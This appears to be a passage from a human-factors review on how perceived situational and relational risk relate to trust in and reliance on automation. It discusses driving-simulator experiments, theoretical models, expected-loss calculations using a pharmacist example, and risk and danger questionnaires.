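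Each participant drove for about ten minutes in each of four conditions, which combined perfect or imperfect warnings with clear air or fog. In the imperfect conditions, three of the ten warnings were false alarms. The researchers placed them at the second, third and fifth encounters because earlier studies had shown that early failures damage trust more than late ones. Fog reduced the visible distance from about 1,000 feet to 500, so drivers saw a stopped vehicle 7 seconds before reaching it instead of 14.

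After each drive, participants rated the automation's competence, predictability, reliability over time, dependability and responsibility from 1 to 7. The trust score was the average of the five ratings. In preliminary results from 27 people, average trust was lower when the warnings were unreliable, while fog made little difference. Petersen and colleagues reported no significance tests for these averages.

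*How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with 37 drivers and reports firmer results. It shares most of its authors with the earlier paper and is probably the full report of the same experiment, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Low reliability reduced trust, but low visibility had no significant effect on it. Trust also grew over time when the system was reliable.

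Drivers who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less, but this relationship was weaker in fog. Trust also helped drivers do well on the letter task, and it helped more when the system was reliable. The result for fog fits the model of Stuck and colleagues fairly well, since a feature of the situation changed how trust was related to behaviour without measurably changing trust itself. It also contradicts the expectation that feeling vulnerable would raise trust.

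The experiment only partly separates the two kinds of risk. In clear air, drivers could see a stopped vehicle about six seconds before the voice announced it, so they had time to judge for themselves which lane it was in. In fog, the voice came about a second before the vehicle appeared. Fog therefore made the road more dangerous and drivers more dependent on the warning, because they could no longer see the vehicle first. Some of fog's effect on monitoring may have come from their inability to check the warning rather than from the danger.

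All the faults in the unreliable warnings were false alarms, which interrupted the letter search but did not let the car run into anything. A system that sometimes stayed silent before a real obstacle would have created much more relational risk. The trust scale also asked whether the automation responded similarly in similar circumstances. Someone who had just heard three false alarms could give a lower rating on that item by reporting what had happened, without feeling any threat. The fall in trust is therefore clear evidence that people notice unreliability, but weaker evidence of how perceived risk affects trust.

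Petersen and colleagues also collected ratings of perceived risk after each drive but did not report them, so the preliminary results do not show how risky the drives felt. Their paper therefore lacks a *manipulation check*, a measurement that shows whether participants felt the difference the experiment was meant to create. If drivers in the simulator did not find the fog threatening, that could explain why it did not change their trust.

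### Nine driving scenarios

Li, Holthausen, Stuck and Walker (2019), in *No Risk No Trust*, measured perceived situational and relational risk directly. They argued that perceived risk matters especially when people first encounter an automated car, because they have little else to judge it by. In the first of two studies, they designed nine driving scenarios to find out what makes a drive seem risky to people. Participants distinguished levels of risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally, both of which people can see from the driver's seat, unlike a road's true accident rate.

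The second study varied the situation's risk and what participants learned in advance about the automation's reliability. Those who were told the system was highly reliable and drove in a low-risk situation reported the most trust, the highest estimate of reliability and the lowest relational risk. Introductory information can therefore change perceived relational risk before people have much chance to test a system. It can help set expectations, but overly optimistic information could make a dangerous system seem safe.

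The association between a low-risk situation and higher trust does not fit well with the Michigan result, in which fog had no significant effect. The kind of situation may explain the difference. Fog mainly affects the driver's view, and the Michigan car handled the road equally well with or without it. A vehicle that behaves abnormally endangers everyone nearby and is also harder for an automated car to handle. A driver who sees one has reason to doubt the automation, so her trust may fall because the situation has also raised relational risk. In that case, the scenario would resemble the system that fails only in storms.

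The participants' experience could also explain the difference. The Michigan drivers spent about 40 minutes with the automation and heard 40 warnings, so they had good evidence of how it performed in both kinds of weather. People who know little about a system have to guess how well it will work, and how the road looks may influence the guess. If so, situational risk should affect trust strongly at first and less as people gain experience. Neither study tested this prediction, which would require following the same people over many drives.

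Taken literally, the definition of relational risk allows for such an influence. Relational risk concerns a particular system in some situation, and nobody can say how risky it is to rely on a car without assuming something about the road. Researchers who want to measure relational risk separately have to tell participants which situation to imagine, or ask about the same system in several situations. Otherwise, a participant who pictures a blizzard and one who pictures a sunny afternoon will give different ratings even if they hold the same opinion of the car.

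### Is relational risk trust in reverse?

The strong negative relationship between relational risk and trust may arise because the two ratings measure the same thing. A pharmacist who rates her software as risky to rely on and also says that she does not trust it may have expressed one opinion twice. One of the Michigan trust questions is how far people can count on the automation to do its job. Someone who answers "not at all" has almost said that relying on it is risky. If the ratings do measure the same thing, the path between relational risk and trust explains nothing, and one of the two variables in the model is redundant.

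Some definitions of trust increase its overlap with risk. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) treats trust as delegating responsibility to the automation and being willing to accept risk and uncertainty, which links trust to risk partly by definition. Defining trust as an attitude avoids this, but questionnaire respondents may still not distinguish trust from risk.

The size of the correlation cannot decide the question alone, because every questionnaire contains some random error, which weakens correlations. In classical test theory, the correlation that researchers observe is

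*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two scales, that is, the share of the variance in each that is not random error. If both are 0.8, two scales that measure exactly opposite things will correlate at −0.8 instead of −1. An observed correlation of −0.8 would then be just what the objection predicts, whereas one of −0.6 would imply a true correlation of −0.75 and leave almost half the variance unshared.

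Even a perfect correlation between trust and relational risk would not prove that they are identical. Most experiments change a system's reliability, and a less reliable system is both less helpful and more dangerous, so trust and relational risk would move in opposite directions even if they were distinct. The results of Li and colleagues have this limitation, since favourable information came with both more trust and less relational risk.

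A better test would lower the relational risk without giving people a reason to trust the system more. Suppose the maker of a stock-ordering program promises to refund every loss that its mistakes cause. The refund applies only to this program, so it does not change the situation in general. The program makes as many mistakes as before, so a pharmacist has no reason to think better of its orders, but relying on it is now less risky for her. If she rates the relational risk lower and her trust the same, she is distinguishing between them. If both ratings change by the same amount, the objection gains support.

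Researchers could also compare people who trust a system equally but differ in how much relational risk they see. If those who see more risk check the output more often, relational risk helps to predict reliance beyond what trust predicts. If it adds nothing, researchers could drop it from their questionnaires and lose little, even if it differs from trust in theory. However, two noisy measures of the same attitude can each appear to improve on predictions made from the other alone, so the test is convincing only if the scales are reliable or the statistical model allows for their errors.

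The two terms also differ in meaning. Trust concerns whether the system will help a person achieve her goals, whereas relational risk concerns what she could lose by relying on it. People may see little relational risk in a program that gives only vague, harmless advice and still have little trust in it, because it doesn't help them. A pharmacist may trust her dose-checking software more than any colleague and still see a serious risk in relying on it for chemotherapy, where one missed error could kill a patient. Trust depends partly on how useful the system is, and relational risk depends partly on how severe the consequences of an error could be, so either can rise without the other falling.

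This reply shows that perceived risk and trust could differ, but researchers still have to show that people's ratings of them do. In everyday use, the systems that help most are usually those that seldom cause harm, so even people who understand the difference will tend to give low risk ratings to the systems they trust. This matters for explaining how trust arises. For example, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) examines whether perceived risk affects trust in automated vehicles through feelings such as anxiety and confidence. If people's ratings of risk were only their trust in reverse, there would be no such effect to explain, and a designer who lowered the risk ratings would raise the trust ratings by definition.

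## How perceived risk enters the decision to rely

If trust and perceived risk are distinct, a theory of reliance has to explain how people combine them when deciding whether to use a system. Four accounts offer an explanation, but they use "perceived risk" to mean such different things that a rise in it makes reliance less likely in one account and more likely in another.

### Trust as a threshold

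Mayer and colleagues propose the simplest rule, which is that a person takes a risk if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. They call this behaviour *risk taking in relationship*, because it exposes her to what one particular party does. A supervisor who hands over an important account faces repercussions if the employee mishandles it, so he needs to trust the employee more than he would for a minor account. Similarly, a pharmacist whose trust in her software stays constant all day might accept its result for a vitamin but not for a chemotherapy drug.

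Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk as a person's beliefs about possible gains and losses that arise for reasons unrelated to the trusted party, which makes it close to situational risk. Their definition is narrower than Sitkin and Pablo's, which covers all uncertainty about how a decision will turn out. Under that wider definition, a pharmacist's doubts about her software would count twice, as low trust and as high risk.

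The threshold rule, that people rely when their trust exceeds the perceived risk, is hard to take literally because trust and risk have no common unit. If a pharmacist rates her trust at 5 out of 7 and the risk at 4, it doesn't follow that her trust is greater. Mayer and colleagues formally propose only that risk taking depends on both trust and perceived risk. A researcher could still test a weaker version of the rule, that among people with equal trust, those who perceive more risk rely less.

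The rule compares only trust with risk, so it also ignores the alternatives to relying on the system, although Mayer and colleagues list these among the circumstances that determine the consequences of trust. Someone has to prepare the chemotherapy prescription, and if the pharmacist makes more mistakes than the software, refusing to rely on the software puts the patient in greater danger.

### One attitude among several

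Lee and See give perceived risk a smaller role. In their model, a person's intention to rely on automation depends on trust together with perceived risk, workload, the effort of engaging the automation and self-confidence. That intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. The model accounts for alternatives to the automation through self-confidence. For example, a pharmacist who doubts her own arithmetic has more reason to use the software, however dangerous the drug is.

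Because the model gives these attitudes no weights, it does not predict how much additional trust would offset a given increase in risk. It is more useful for explaining what happens after someone decides whether to rely on automation. People can observe some automation, such as a pump controller, only while relying on it. An operator who takes over because the risk seems high therefore cannot see whether the controller has improved. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover when automation becomes more reliable. Perceived risk could keep trust low for a long time by discouraging use.

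### AI decision aids

Solberg, Kaarstad and colleagues (2022) adapted the theory of Mayer and colleagues to decision aids in *A Conceptual Model of Trust, Perceived Risk, and Reliance on AI Decision Aids*. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) base a study of gig drivers, *Missing Pieces*, on this model. They describe a person as having a baseline trust in an aid, and the risk she perceives in a situation as affecting how far she acts on that trust by relying on the aid. She may trust the aid in general but still fear that relying on it in an especially uncertain situation would end badly.

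On this view, perceived risk changes the link between trust and reliance. Suppose that, for harmless drugs, pharmacists who trust their software accept 90% of its results unchecked and those who distrust it accept 50%. If risk affected reliance independently of trust, both figures might fall by 30 points for dangerous drugs, to 60% and 20%, and the gap between the groups would still be 40 points. If risk changes the link, the figures might fall to 60% and 45%, which would narrow the gap to 15 points. Researchers need to measure trust and vary risk in the same study to distinguish these possibilities.

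In the model, the outcomes of past decisions can change both what a person thinks of the aid and how risky the situation seems. Chen and colleagues gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated the earnings. The drivers' trust in the tool and their willingness to rely on it both depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. This agrees with the model but does not distinguish between the two effects, because a driver who earned less than predicted could blame the tool or decide that the work was less predictable than he had thought. Chen and colleagues had also predicted, partly from the model, that showing a range of possible earnings would lower trust by making errors more visible, but the ranges raised trust.

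IFE's *Trust in AI*, a web page from the research institute behind the model, gives examples of perceived risk besides wrong answers. People may worry about exposing sensitive information, inviting sabotage, or losing their skills or jobs to the system. These worries need not decrease as an aid improves. A pharmacist has more reason to fear for her job if the software is excellent, so her trust and this kind of perceived risk could rise together. There is some evidence that the kind of risk matters. In a survey of 192 people for *Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a master's thesis, only certain kinds of perceived situational risk were associated with less reliance on AI aids.

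### The prospects without the system

Wisniewski and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe the decision to rely on a system as a comparison. A person weighs her prospects if she uses the system, which they call perceived trustworthiness, against her prospects if she does not, which they call perceived risk. Each is a range of possible gains and losses with their probabilities.

In one example, an accident has blocked the interstate, and a navigation system tells a driver to take the next exit. Taking the exit would get the driver to work early, and staying on the interstate would almost certainly make the driver late. But a driver who got through quickly the day before may expect the interstate to be clear, and one who has had trouble with the navigation system may expect the detour to be slow. Such a driver stays on the interstate. In the Sandia terms, this driver rejects the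 system partly because the perceived risk is too low, whereas under the rule of Mayer and colleagues, low perceived risk is a reason to rely on the system.

Wisniewski and colleagues take their usage from Mayer and colleagues, who confine perceived risk to matters outside the relationship with the trusted party. "Outside the relationship" can mean the dangers a person faces whatever she does, or how she would fare without the other party's help. The threshold rule makes sense only on the first reading, because poor prospects without help are a reason to accept help. Wisniewski and colleagues also count the effort of engaging automation as part of perceived risk, whereas Lee and See list it separately. But that effort is a drawback of using the system, so it belongs on the other side of Wisniewski and colleagues' comparison.

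| Account | What "perceived risk" covers | Effect when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Possible gains and losses that do not come from the trusted party | Less reliance |
| Lee and See | One attitude among several, separate from workload and self-confidence | One influence on the intention to rely, with no stated weight |
| Solberg and colleagues | Uncertainty about outcomes in the present situation | A change in how far trust leads to reliance |
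| Wisniewski and colleagues | How things would go without the system | More reliance |

A questionnaire item such as "How risky is this situation?" therefore cannot test all four accounts. Testing the Sandia model requires asking how well the person expects to manage alone.

Of the four, the Sandia model shows most clearly that the choice depends on the alternative. It does not specify how people compare two ranges of outcomes. One driver may compare the most likely arrival times and another the worst ones, so they can decide differently even if they expect the same traffic. Wisniewski and colleagues also doubt that people perceive complete probability distributions, and they advise researchers not to try to measure them. They treat the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the system, which omits the pharmacist's most common response to a dangerous prescription, using the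 software and checking its result.

### An illustration with expected losses

Comparing expected losses makes the choice definite and leaves room for checking. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. The software makes an error in 5% of prescriptions and the pharmacist, working by hand, in 10%. An error that reaches the patient costs *L*, measured in minutes of work that she would give to prevent it. Working by hand takes 3 minutes. Checking the software's result takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of its errors, so that errors remain in 1% of prescriptions. The expected cost of each option is:

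follow the software: 0.05 × *L*

check its result: 2 + 0.01 × *L*

work by hand: 3 + 0.10 × *L*

Checking takes 2 minutes and saves 0.04 × *L*, so it is better than following when *L* exceeds 50. Working by hand is never best because it takes longer than checking and leaves ten times as many errors.

Suppose a second program makes errors in 15% of cases and the pharmacist cannot check it, perhaps because it shows a dose without the data behind it. Following it carries an expected loss of 0.15 × *L*. Working by hand takes 3 minutes but reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × *L*, so it is better once *L* exceeds 60 minutes.

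| Cost of an error (*L*) | Follow, 5% errors | Check, 5% errors | Work by hand | Follow, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 3 | 2.6 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12 | 103 | 150 |

Higher stakes favour checking whenever a check can catch some of the errors, but they favour abandoning the system only if the person performs better than it does. If the pharmacist could not check the first program, following it would remain the best choice at any value of *L*, because her own error rate is higher. At *L* = 1,000, going back to working by hand out of caution would double her expected loss. A pharmacist who followed the threshold rule would make this mistake if her perceived risk rose with the stakes while her trust stayed the same.

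Even a program that performs worse than the pharmacist can be worth using if she can check its output. If a check caught 80% of the second program's errors, using it with checks would cost 2 + 0.03 × *L*, which is less than working by hand at any value of *L*. So when people keep using a poor system even though much is at stake, this doesn't prove that they trust it too much, because they may be checking it.

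When nothing is at stake, as in the training room, following the system is always the best choice. *PA-User* (2026) presents a similar choice in a computer simulation of people reading AI-generated content, who can accept, verify or discard each item. The simulated user accepts everything when the stakes are set to zero.

Severity is also separate from reliability in this calculation. The software's error rate is 5% at every value of *L*, so higher stakes change what the pharmacist should do but give her no reason to think the software errs more often.

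In practice, the software can be less reliable where the stakes are higher, for instance if chemotherapy doses are harder to calculate than vitamin doses. The pharmacist may also apply a higher standard on the cancer ward. She might accept an error rate of 5% for vitamins but not for chemotherapy, so she could rate her trust lower for chemotherapy while believing that the software is equally accurate for both.

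### Misjudged error rates

People decide whether to rely on a system based on the error rate they think it has, which may be wrong. If the pharmacist believes the software's error rate is *q*, checking seems worthwhile to her once *L* exceeds 2 / (0.8 × *q*). This threshold is 50 when *q* = 5% and 250 when *q* = 1%.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, and she believes that the software errs in 1% of cases when the true figure is 5%. She follows it and saves 2 minutes per prescription, but her expected loss from errors rises by 4. An employer who measured only speed would see the time saved and miss the greater loss from errors.

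Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people also choose how *long* to check. The chance of finding an error rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, the best checking time is

*V* = *k* × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

Here *c* is the time lost to an error that gets through, *R* is the time needed to repair one that the person catches, and *q*₀ is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through, so *q*₀ is about 0.85%. Doubling *c* to 1,200 minutes lowers *q*₀ to 0.42%. For a program that errs in 5% of cases, the best checking time then rises from about 9 minutes to about 12. Higher stakes therefore favour longer and more frequent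 checks, but doubling the stakes does not double the best checking time.

Overestimating a system's reliability can waste more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, with the same 5 minutes, a person who thinks a system is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, including the time lost to additional errors. A person who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption about how errors are found, and Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people.

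### Redone work and other people's losses

*L* is the loss to the person who decides, and other people may have much more to lose. Suppose an error causes the pharmacy a loss of 100, but the pharmacist gives it a weight of only 30 because she will rarely hear about the consequences. Her expected loss is then 1.5 if she follows the software and 2.3 if she checks, so she follows it. The pharmacy's expected loss is 5 if she follows and 3 if she checks. She therefore relies on the software more than her employer would want, even though she has judged both the software and her own interests correctly.

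*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a general model of a worker who chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it to an AI system, and delegating it and verifying the result. The worker's gain from verifying rises with the loss from failure and with the system's error rate. In the model, the choice can change abruptly, so two workers with almost the same skill at finding errors may work in quite different ways. A better AI system can also lower the quality of the work, because people who are bad at checking may stop doing the task themselves.

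Their model also includes the work of redoing a task when a check finds an error, which the illustration leaves out. If the pharmacist had to redo each of those prescriptions by hand, with her usual 3 minutes and 10% error rate, the expected loss from checking would be 2.12 + 0.014 × *L*. Checking would then be better than following only when *L* exceeded about 59, rather than 50.

The assumed success rate of checking matters far more. Huang and colleagues apply their model to one clinician who read 38 sets of chest images with and without AI. They estimate that checking took about 60% as long as reading the images unaided, much as in the illustration, but caught only about 9% of the AI system's errors. At that rate, the pharmacist would have no reason to check until *L* exceeded about 430. The estimate is rough, because it comes from one person and counts a reading as correct only if it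 agrees with the experts on all 14 conditions, but it does show that checking can take a long time and still catch few errors.

### Objections to the calculation

Few pharmacists calculate expected losses at the counter, but the predictions do not require this because they concern the direction in which behaviour changes. A pharmacist who habitually checks dangerous drugs and lets vitamins through makes nearly the same choices as one who calculates. Lijo also cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. Departures from the product rule mainly move the limits. With the decision weights that Kahneman and Tversky estimated, a 5% chance of error counts as about 11% and a 1% chance as about 4%, so the limit above which checking seems worthwhile would fall from 50 minutes to about 28. A pharmacist who has never seen the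 software fail may set the limit much higher.

Blame is harder to accommodate, because it can depend on how an error came about. With the program that errs in 15% of cases and cannot be checked, suppose the pharmacist expects extra blame, equivalent to losing 30 minutes, for an error she makes after ignoring the software. Working by hand is then worthwhile only if *L* exceeds 120, twice the original limit. If she instead expects that blame for accepting a wrong result, she will work by hand even when the error itself does no harm. Anticipated regret could have the same effects even if nobody else learns of the error.

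People may be more exposed to blame when they rely on a machine than when they rely on a colleague. Lee and See discuss an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could hand control of a pump to automation or to what they believed was another operator. One explanation they offer for differences in delegation is that people regard the final responsibility as their own when working with automation but as shared when working with another person.

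Defenders of the calculation can count blame and regret as part of the loss. But if researchers adjust these amounts after seeing what people chose, the calculation can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing. It stays testable only if researchers measure the expected blame separately or hold it constant while varying the harm.

Time pressure can leave people with no option but to rely on a system. A pharmacist who has to clear each prescription within a minute has no time to check the output or do the work by hand, so she follows the software however serious an error would be. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where adding a time limit pushes workers towards delegation and weaker checks. In emergencies the stakes and the time pressure often rise together, so people may rely on a system more when more is at stake.

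## Measuring perceived risk

To test any of these accounts, researchers have to measure the risk a person perceives. Most ask people, either with a single question or with a *scale*, a set of questions whose answers are combined into a score. Others calculate risk from how often people and machines fail. These measures cover different parts of risk, so two studies that report "perceived risk" can have measured different things.

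### Single questions and short scales

In a virtual-reality experiment, 65 participants rode in a capsule to a faulty transmitter and walked out to it over a ramp. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some trials and 70 metres in others. After their first and last block of trials at each height, participants rated the statement "Walking over the ramp felt risky" on a six-point scale. They rated the high ramp as clearly riskier, and height accounted for about half of the variance in ratings that other effects did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.51). One question was therefore enough to confirm that raising the ramp increased perceived risk.

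The ratings do not show why the high ramp felt risky. A fall from 70 metres is more severe than a fall from half a metre, but some participants may also have felt less steady on the high ramp and thought a fall more likely. The ratings dropped during the experiment, mostly for the high ramp. Participants may have decided that they were unlikely to fall, realised that a virtual fall does not hurt, or stopped being afraid without changing their minds about how likely or harmful a fall was.

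The statement also does not distinguish the ramp's risk from the risk of relying on the automated aid. The ramp broke if participants coated it with the wrong alloy, and the aid helped them find the right one, so anyone who doubted the aid had an extra reason to call the walk risky. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants with a simple aid and those whose aid named the alloy. But both aids were always right, and an unreliable one might well have changed the ratings.

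A single answer also contains more random error than the combined answers to several similar questions. If one question has reliability *r*, the reliability of *k* comparable questions together is

*k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

With *r* = 0.5, four questions reach a reliability of 0.8.

Chancey's short scale of 2016 has this advantage. Chancey adapted it from a scale by Simon and colleagues (2000), who studied how people decide to start companies. The researchers in the ramp experiment translated it into German and left out one item that did not suit the task. Participants answered the remaining four items on a 12-point scale, and the researchers added the answers to give a score from 4 to 48. Scores were again higher for the high ramp, with a partial eta squared of 0.28. Participants answered the scale only after the last block at each height, when they had grown used to the ramp, so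 this smaller effect does not show that the scale is less sensitive than the single statement.

Adding the answers together hides any pattern in them. A participant who answers 12, 12, 1 and 1 gets the same total, 26, as one who answers 7, 6, 7 and 6. The evidence for a scale also depends partly on its wording, so researchers who adapt it to a new task need to test it again. Questions that suit the founding of a company may work differently for a walk over a ramp. The difference in scores between the ramps shows that this version responds to height, but not whether it responds to likelihood, severity or both.

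### Separate scales for the situation and the system

Testing Stuck and Tomlinson's model requires separate measures of situational and relational risk, which a general rating of risk doesn't provide. Rachel Stuck developed and validated a scale for each in her 2020 thesis at Georgia Tech. If a hospital replaces its pharmacists' software and nothing else changes, the pharmacists' relational risk scores should change much more than their situational risk scores.

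The two scores separate risk by source but not by component. A pharmacist who expects many trivial errors and one who expects a single fatal error could both have a high relational score. To distinguish both source and component, researchers would need six scores, three for likelihood, severity and uncertainty in the situation and three for the same components in relying on the system.

### Six kinds of risk in intelligent systems

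Other scales divide perceived risk by what people might lose. Stone and Grønhaug (1993), in *Perceived Risk*, tested the kinds of loss that consumer researchers distinguish, which together accounted for a very high fraction of the overall risk that people perceived. Financial, social and the other kinds of risk appeared to affect overall risk through psychological risk, which suggests that people find a purchase risky largely because the possible losses worry them.

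A recent preprint, *Measuring perceived risk in intelligent system interaction*, presents a scale for automated vehicles and for systems that support medical or financial decisions. Its developers drew up questions from the literature and gave them to a first sample of 644. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. With a second sample of 639 they ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed grouping fits new data. Six groups, or factors, emerged:

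- third-party risk
- operational cost risk
- social appraisal risk
- probability and severity risk
- affective risk
- performance integrity risk

Several of these resemble the older kinds of loss. Social appraisal risk, for example, corresponds to social risk, and affective risk is close to psychological risk. Probability and severity, however, are components of every kind of loss. A pharmacist who trusts the software may fear mild teasing from her colleagues, which she thinks very likely, or the loss of their respect, which she thinks very unlikely. A score for social appraisal risk alone would not distinguish these fears.

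The scale also combines probability and severity into one score, so a pharmacist who expects frequent, trivial errors could score the same as one who expects rare, fatal errors. None of the six factors is named for uncertainty, so researchers can't get a separate score for it. Someone who has no idea how often a system fails may still express this when answering questions about its performance or her feelings.

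The developers report that the scale is reliable, that it has discriminant validity (it separates things that ought to differ), and that it predicts trust, satisfaction and intention to use a system. The prediction of trust is hard to interpret because one factor, performance integrity risk, may overlap with trust. If this factor covers doubts about whether a system will work properly, a high score is close to a statement of distrust. The objection that relational risk duplicates trust would then apply to this factor more than to the other five. The overlap also depends on how researchers measure trust. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, describes a proliferation of constructs and very uneven validation.

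A correlation between the total score and trust could come mostly from performance integrity risk. Suppose this factor correlates at −0.7 with trust and at 0.6 with probability and severity risk. Even without a separate connection to trust, probability and severity risk would correlate with trust at −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42. This correlation would disappear once a researcher controlled for performance integrity risk. Reporting how each factor relates to trust with the others held constant would show whether this happens.

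Researchers could test whether performance integrity is a kind of risk or just trust by keeping a program's error rate the same and changing only the stakes, for instance from vitamins to chemotherapy. Ratings of probability and severity should rise because an error would now do more harm. If ratings of performance integrity did not change, they would reflect people's opinion of the program and little of the danger they perceive.

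### Perceived danger of robots

In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) developed a scale for measuring the perceived danger of robots and published its questions and results in detail. They define perceived danger as the anticipation of harmful consequences from an actual or imagined interaction with another entity. They began with 22 questions and showed each of 340 people one of four videos, including one of a robotic arm flipping a person upside down and one of a four-legged robot walking towards someone. Participants imagined being the person in the video and answered each question on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

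The answers fell into four groups, and the researchers kept three questions from each. The *Perceived Danger Scale (PD)* entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about robots, lists the final 12 questions in the version for people who have met a robot in person.

| Group | Participants rate |
|---|---|
| Affective states | how nervous, how anxious and how stressed they felt |
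| Physical vulnerability | how exposed to injury they were, how severely they might have been injured, how likely the robot was to cause pain |
| Ominousness | how menacing, how threatening and how intimidating the robot was |
| Cognitive readiness | how alert, how vigilant and how cautious they were |

The score is the average of all 12 answers, although researchers can use each group alone. Molan and colleagues justify the average with a *bifactor model*, in which every answer reflects both general perceived danger and something specific to its group. In a second study, with 159 people and new videos, this model fitted better than models with a single factor or four separate factors.

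People then ranked three videos from least to most dangerous, or from least to most safe. The new scale predicted both rankings better than the perceived-safety scale of the Godspeed questionnaires, which are commonly used in research on robots. The comparison somewhat favoured the new scale, because the Godspeed scale has only three questions, all about emotion, such as whether a person feels anxious or relaxed.

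Finally, 21 people watched a real four-legged robot fetch a screwdriver and drop it about a metre in front of them. Their average score was 2.09 when the robot walked at 0.5 metres per second and 2.37 at 2 metres per second. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) but unsurprisingly small, since the researchers had told participants about the robot's safeguards. The average does not show which answers changed. Participants may have thought an injury was more likely, or they may only have felt more nervous. If the faster robot had changed the answers in only one of the four groups, scores in that group would have risen by 1.12 points, four times the overall difference.

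In this study, the general factor accounted for about 67% of the variance in total scores, compared with 86% to 94% in the video studies. The figure is rough because the sample was small, but it gives some reason to look at the groups separately when people face a real machine. The HRI Scale Database rates the scale's validation at 100%, but the database's checklist mostly records whether developers carried out and reported the usual steps, such as estimating reliability. It does not grade how convincing the results are.

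Likelihood and severity belong to the same group here too, as they do in the scale for intelligent systems. People may still be able to tell them apart, because factor analysis only shows which answers vary together in a particular set of cases. In the videos, a robot that looked likely to hurt someone may also have looked able to hurt them badly. If people rate only two robots, one that rarely scratches someone and one that often breaks bones, their ratings of likelihood and severity will be perfectly correlated. If they also rate a robot that often scratches someone and one that rarely breaks bones, the correlation can drop to zero.

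There is a practical reason to measure the two separately. Molan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the possible severity of an injury, along with a general impression that something was unsafe, mattered most when people judged whether to act cautiously. A researcher with only a combined score could not test whether the same is true of automation.

The questions about readiness cause a different problem in studies of reliance. Being alert, vigilant and cautious is partly a response to danger, and a vigilant person is likely to check what a machine does. If researchers used the full score to predict how closely people monitor a robot, the score would already include some of the vigilance they were trying to predict. They could avoid this by leaving out those three questions. They would have to change more of the questionnaire for software that only displays a dose, since few pharmacists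 would find such software menacing.

### Adding and multiplying ratings

Researchers who ask about likelihood and severity separately have to decide how to combine the answers. The product rule is to multiply them, but it applies to probabilities and amounts, and questionnaires usually yield ratings. Multiplying ratings makes sense only if both scales have a true zero and equal steps.

Suppose a pharmacist rates three possible errors for likelihood and severity, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The last column shows the product of the two ratings if the researcher numbers the same seven boxes from 0 to 6.

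| Error | Likelihood | Severity | Sum | Product (1–7) | Product (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name on a label | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed drug interaction | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Dose slightly too high | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The misspelt name is the greatest risk by the sum, the second greatest by the first product and no risk by the second, although the pharmacist's opinions are the same in every column. The order by sum stays the same whichever way the researcher numbers the boxes, because changing the numbering takes two points off every error's total. However, by the sum, a harmless error is a serious risk merely because it is common.

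Numbering the boxes from 0 gives a harmless error a risk of zero, but this works only if people who tick the lowest box mean "none". Many would tick it for a drug error that they thought almost impossible, and a fatal error would then count as no risk, whatever its true probability.

Unequal steps between ratings distort products even when the zero is right. Multiplying treats a severity of 6 as twice a severity of 3, but the pharmacist may have used 3 for a headache and 6 for a stroke. Suppose her likelihood ratings of 3 and 6 stand for probabilities of 1% and 10%, and her severity ratings of 3 and 6 stand for losses worth 10 and 1,000 minutes of work. An error with likelihood 6 and severity 3 then has an expected loss of 1 minute, while one with likelihood 3 and severity 6 has an expected loss of 10 minutes, yet both have a product of 18. Adding the ratings also depends on equal steps,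 and it gives both errors a sum of 9.

In a statistical analysis, researchers can avoid the problem of the zero by entering likelihood, severity and their product as three separate predictors. If *l* and *s* are the ratings from 0 to 6, the product under the other numbering is

(*l* + 1) × (*s* + 1) = *l* × *s* + *l* + *s* + 1

The higher numbering therefore mixes the sum into the product. An analysis makes the same predictions with either numbering if it includes *l* and *s* as well as their product, but not if it includes only the product. The same applies to larger models. *Reconceptualizing Trust* (Erchov, 2017) found that trust was best predicted by a three-way interaction, which is the product of the measurements of goal importance, reliance and uncertainty.

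None of this corrects unequal steps on a rating scale. Researchers can avoid them by asking for quantities with equal units, such as the number of errors expected in 1,000 prescriptions and the money an error would cost. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. It is still unclear whether this matches the risk people perceive, given how much dread and other feelings affect their judgements, so it helps to ask for an overall rating as well and compare it with the expected loss.

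### Failure rates and points lost

Performance records offer numbers with a true zero and no need for a questionnaire. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose two failure rates for a given period and a ratio between them:

*R*(automation) = tasks failed with the automation on / all tasks done with the automation on

*R*(manual) = tasks failed by hand / all tasks done by hand

relative risk = *R*(automation) / *R*(manual)

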